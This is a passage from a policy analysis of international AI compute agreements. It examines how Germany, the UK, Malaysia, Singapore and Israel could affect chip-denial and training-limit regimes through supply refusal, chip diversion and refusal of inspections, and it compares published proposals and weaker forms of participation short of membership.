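Refusing to supply an input does serious damage only if the input takes a long time to replace, because otherwise members can use their stocks or wait for a replacement. Of the five smaller holders, only Germany clearly has such an input. Even a German refusal would do little to defeat a limits agreement, because scarcer chips would hardly hinder members who want to slow AI development. The 2025 draft agreement allows its Council to cap the number of AI chips produced each year. Members would still want new chips to run existing AI services, so a German ban on mirror exports would cost them money, but it wouldn't help anyone train a forbidden model.

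How much a holder could help a rival depends on how long the rival would need without that help. This can be very different from how long the coalition would need to replace the holder. For example, ASML has little need for a retired Zeiss engineer because it can buy finished mirrors, but China's EUV project might save years by hiring one.

Replacement time doesn't matter for diversion, because a country outside the coalition can divert chips without making anything. It needs only a port, some warehouses and officials who don't inspect shipments closely. The harm depends on how many chips get through and how many the coalition can tolerate.

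A shipment the size of the one in Singapore's $390 million case would contain about 10,400 accelerators, by the earlier estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of proposals for international AI agreements, cites Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch attributes at least 1.12 million to China. If the whole shipment reached China, the Chinese stock would grow by less than 1 percent, so a denial coalition could tolerate several such leaks a year.

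For a limits agreement, the same shipment could be a disaster. The 2025 draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, which would take 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips about two years. If the shipment consisted of H100s and its new owner could network them properly, the time needed would be:

**730 days × 16 / 10,400 ≈ 1.1 days**

The draft's limit is deliberately low, below the training runs of many models from 2025. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that Belfield reports for extra regulatory scrutiny, the run would take nearly four months, which is still short enough for a hidden data centre to complete it. A limits agreement therefore has to track the absolute number of chips it can't account for, while a coalition that only denies chips can work with percentages.

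When a state refuses inspections, replacement time matters only in some cases. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes inspections of data centres and chip factories as "access-dependent" because the host has to let the inspectors in. If a state refuses access to a packaging plant, coalition members can send their dies elsewhere, so the refusal has much the same effect as cutting off supply. But they can't move accelerators out of a data centre in a country that won't admit them.

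### The five states compared

In this table, "high" means that the state could do serious harm and the members would have no quick remedy.

| State | Refusing supply | Supplying a rival | Diversion | Denying inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | High: replacing EUV mirrors takes five to ten years | High: a new EUV industry needs its mask tools, lasers and optics specialists | Medium: no customs border with the Netherlands | Medium: data centres, Zeiss's delivery records |
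| UK | Low: delivered designs keep working, and x86 is available | Medium: Arm's best cores would help Chinese servers, but American rules also cover them | Low: far from the known smuggling routes | Medium: data centres, AI researchers, Arm's royalty records |
| Malaysia | Low for now: its plants package hardly any leading accelerators | Low: foreign firms own most of the important plants | High: a busy port, and data centres that can serve as a cover story | High: data centres, and later Intel's packaging complex |
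| Singapore | Low for now: Micron's HBM plant has yet to start production | Medium: its toolmakers sell machines for packaging and HBM | High: traders there order servers for use elsewhere | High: company, billing and shipping records |
| Israel | Medium: a new design team needs about five years, but existing chips stay in production | Medium: its engineers could join Chinese firms | Low: far from the known smuggling routes | High by 2030: plans for more than 200,000 accelerators |

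Germany, Malaysia and Singapore should matter most to a denial coalition, because its main concerns should be help to a rival and the diversion of chips. It doesn't need to inspect an Israeli data centre if it is content for Israel to have the chips.

In a limits agreement, German know-how matters less, at least for some years. If China is a member, Zeiss's engineers would have no obvious rival to help, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory couldn't yet make frontier AI chips. Israel and the UK matter more because they have data centres and technical staff, whatever they contribute to chipmaking. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on AI research would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. For the UK, this is probably a bigger issue than Arm. Belfield names AI talent rather than processor designs as the UK's potential contribution to a joint project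 with the United States.

For a limits agreement, a country that makes no chips but has 200,000 accelerators would matter as much as Israel, so a list of second-tier chokepoint holders is the wrong place to start. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly.

### What published proposals assume

Belfield models his Secure Chips Agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import large numbers of the best AI chips only if a new International AI Agency found that it followed certain safeguards. Belfield says the agreement needs the active participation of only five producer states, which are the ones that would have to withhold chips. But any state that wanted to import the chips in large numbers would have to accept the safeguards, so the agreement would reach Malaysia and Israel too.

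He expects the producers to cooperate because none of them would tolerate, or sell chips to, a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by not regulating them and so undercuts the producers' own rules. This is plausible if a country openly sets itself up as a haven. The argument is weaker for a country that has good rules but too few officers to enforce them, because the producers may not notice anything wrong.

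Belfield's tracking system has the same weakness. It would begin with a registry based on reports from only six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They know where they sent their chips but not necessarily where a reseller sends them next. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder would be held responsible, and random audits are supposed to make that threat credible. But the last holder may be a shell company in Kuala Lumpur with no assets, and only Malaysian authorities can compel it to reveal its owners.

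The 2025 draft agreement gives member states many more duties. They must register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. But it also leaves some work in the second-tier states unassigned:

| Task | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | 2025 draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Counting EUV optics at Zeiss | Lists advanced optics as a chokepoint, but gives nobody this task | Monitors "key inputs", but leaves the details to an annex |
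| Controlling Arm's new designs | Concentrates on finished AI chips and advanced equipment | Restricts transfers of chips and equipment, without mentioning processor designs |
| Tracking dies through packaging | Allows audits of suppliers from fabs to data centres | Requires monitoring of testing, packaging and assembly |
| Checking chips in transit | Holds the last recorded owner responsible | Gives inspectors access to members' transport hubs, but not to those of outsiders |

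The draft also requires members to restrict research on more efficient AI chips and on better ways of making them. This rule could easily cover Zeiss's work on its next mirrors and some of the work at Israeli design centres. Germany and Israel would have to restrict some of their most successful firms, which gives them a strong reason to stay out of the coalition.

Research on verification has concentrated on finished chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start counting chips there, and that the chips go through further steps before they reach a data centre. It also recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment, partly to limit the number of countries whose cooperation an agreement needs. By that reasoning, a coalition that let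 advanced packaging spread to Penang and Singapore would have to include both Malaysia and Singapore.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals and found that seven include a register of chip locations and six track production. Only three include inspections of chip factories, and only two control exports of factory equipment. Their own analysis covers technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are the main problems that a Malaysian warehouse or a German mirror factory would cause.

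A few proposals go further up the supply chain. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests restricting access to EUV machines and to materials such as silicon wafers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring key materials and components along with chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) comes closest to placing a duty on Zeiss. In its hypothetical scheme, certain suppliers upstream of the fabs would report on chipmaking machines and let inspectors monitor their purchases. The most centralised suppliers might also have to accept cameras and permanent checks on everything leaving their sites. Zeiss is as centralised as a supplier can be, but any of this would require German inspectors or German consent.

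### A limits agreement without Germany and Malaysia

Suppose the leading six adopt the 2025 draft, with a side arrangement for Taiwan, and Germany and Malaysia stay outside.

With Germany outside the agreement, Zeiss still sends EUV optics from Oberkochen to ASML, because the agreement restricts what members send to outsiders but not what they buy from them. Inspectors count the finished machine at ASML. It can go to TSMC only if the United States and China both approve, because the draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. So far, the agreement has lost only a second count of the optics through Germany's absence.

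Leaving Germany out would disrupt exports to it, because members must normally refuse to send AI chips or chipmaking equipment to an outsider. ASML might need special permission to send a measuring tool to its own plant in Berlin. German companies could no longer buy accelerators. They would also have difficulty buying most modern processors, because members need authorisation to send outsiders any chip of the 28-nanometre generation or newer. The German government could retaliate by blocking exports of the mirrors. The members would have turned a cooperative supplier into a hostile one by applying their own rules, so they would probably have to exempt Germany or let it in.

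An exemption would also make it easier to hide chips, because there is no customs border between Germany and the Netherlands. Someone could drive a truckload of accelerators from a declared data centre near Eindhoven to an undeclared one in Germany in an hour or two. Dutch inspectors would notice that chips were missing, but they couldn't search for them in Germany. The Netherlands could try to license chip shipments within the EU on national security grounds, but it would have trouble checking the trucks. It would be much easier for the EU countries to join together.

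Malaysia's absence causes less trouble for new chips. A shipment of 2,000 accelerators in 250 servers might go by sea from Taiwan to the Netherlands, changing ships at Port Klang. The sender would give notice, and the Taiwanese and Dutch governments would agree on the route. Inspectors would seal the containers in Taiwan and count the contents on arrival. If only 1,936 accelerators arrived, eight servers would be missing. Even if each accelerator were no faster than an H100, the 64 missing ones would be four times the largest cluster that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored.

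The inspectors can't search Port Klang, but they can insist that the next shipment go by air or on a ship that doesn't stop there. This adds some cost and inconvenience. Intel could likewise package chips at sites in other countries instead of Penang.

Accelerators already in Malaysia when the agreement begins are a much harder problem. Members have 120 days to register their clusters, and they must open a suspicious site within 24 hours if the Council orders an inspection. Malaysia would have neither duty. Members could use NVIDIA's sales records to estimate how many chips were in the country, but not to find them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 5,000 H100s could exceed the draft's training limit in 2.3 days.

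The members could stop selling chips to Malaysia and wait for the old ones to wear out, which should take only a few years, according to the draft's commentary. But training methods are also improving. By the estimate used in the draft, training a model of a given ability takes a third as many operations each year as the year before. If a fifth of the untracked chips failed each year (an invented figure), the rest could still do 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times as much useful training as in the previous year. Waiting therefore helps only if the agreement's limits on research slow this progress a great deal, and those limits wouldn't bind Malaysia.

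*The Closing Window* suggests that economic and diplomatic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few uncooperative states, unless they held too much untracked hardware. Malaysia depends heavily on trade with the United States and China, so it would probably give in if both demanded access. It might satisfy them without joining the coalition.

### Cheaper ties than membership

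A supply contract is the simplest alternative. ASML and Zeiss already have one, and both have strong reasons to keep it. But a contract binds a company and not its government, so it would do little against an export ban. Members could also pay for a reserve of optics outside Germany, which would need about 33 sets to cover six months at 65 machines a year. However, Zeiss's capacity already limits how many machines ASML can build, so each set in the reserve would delay a machine a customer wants now.

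Matching national controls suit a denial coalition better. Germany could restrict sales of mask tools to China, and Malaysia already requires permits for American AI chips, without either country sitting on a council. Such controls give the coalition most of what it needs to hold back rival industries and some of what it needs to prevent diversion. But each government decides how strictly to apply its rules and can drop them if it is offered better terms.

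A limits agreement also needs inspection agreements, and Taiwan offers a good precedent. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. The 2025 draft's commentary proposes something similar for Taiwan's chip factories. Malaysia could sign a version that covered its data centres, packaging plants and container terminals. Such agreements might take too long to reach. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not get a model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

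Some checks could begin sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covers ways to verify where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce all of these methods in about a year. The US government, the exporters or accredited private auditors could carry out the checks. Malaysia might accept a private auditor more readily than an American official, though the auditor would still need permission to enter.

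Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometres away (0.005 × 200,000 / 2). Kuala Lumpur is within that distance and China isn't. This would replace some of what a coalition wants from Malaysian customs. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from a different machine nearby, and Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that such a system was two to four years away.

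Packaging plants could be useful places for inspections. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing finished chips with a small security processor that responds to tampering, which engineers could add after fabrication but before shipping. If an agreement required this, inspectors would want to watch this step. An inspection agreement for Intel's plant in Penang might then be more useful than a Malaysian promise to keep packaging chips.

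Observer status is the weakest tie by itself, because an observer can attend meetings but has no duty to supply anything, withhold anything or allow inspections. It could still make other ties more acceptable. The 2025 draft lets the Council invite selected members to debates and give them sensitive information, without giving them a vote. If Germany had to apply rules on optics that it couldn't veto, it would at least want to hear the reasons and object before the Council decided. Belfield expects the agency he proposes to grow out of the international network of government AI safety institutes, which in 2024 already included Germany, the UK and Singapore, but not Israel or Malaysia.

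Full membership is harder to end than most of these ties. Malaysia's trade ministry could presumably drop its permit rule in weeks, but under the 2025 draft a departing member would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, remove or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This protects the other members, but it makes joining a much bigger decision. A German government might reasonably refuse to promise that a future government would dismantle advanced chip factories if it wanted to leave.

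Membership could also have different levels. Belfield points to the F-35 fighter programme, whose foreign partners had three levels of participation, with different contributions, access to technology and places in the queue for aircraft. An AI agreement could offer chips in return for inspections, and limit research only in states with a large AI or chip industry. Malaysia might well accept the lowest level. The 2025 draft doesn't allow this because it reserves AI chips for full members, but it would need an exception for Taiwan anyway.
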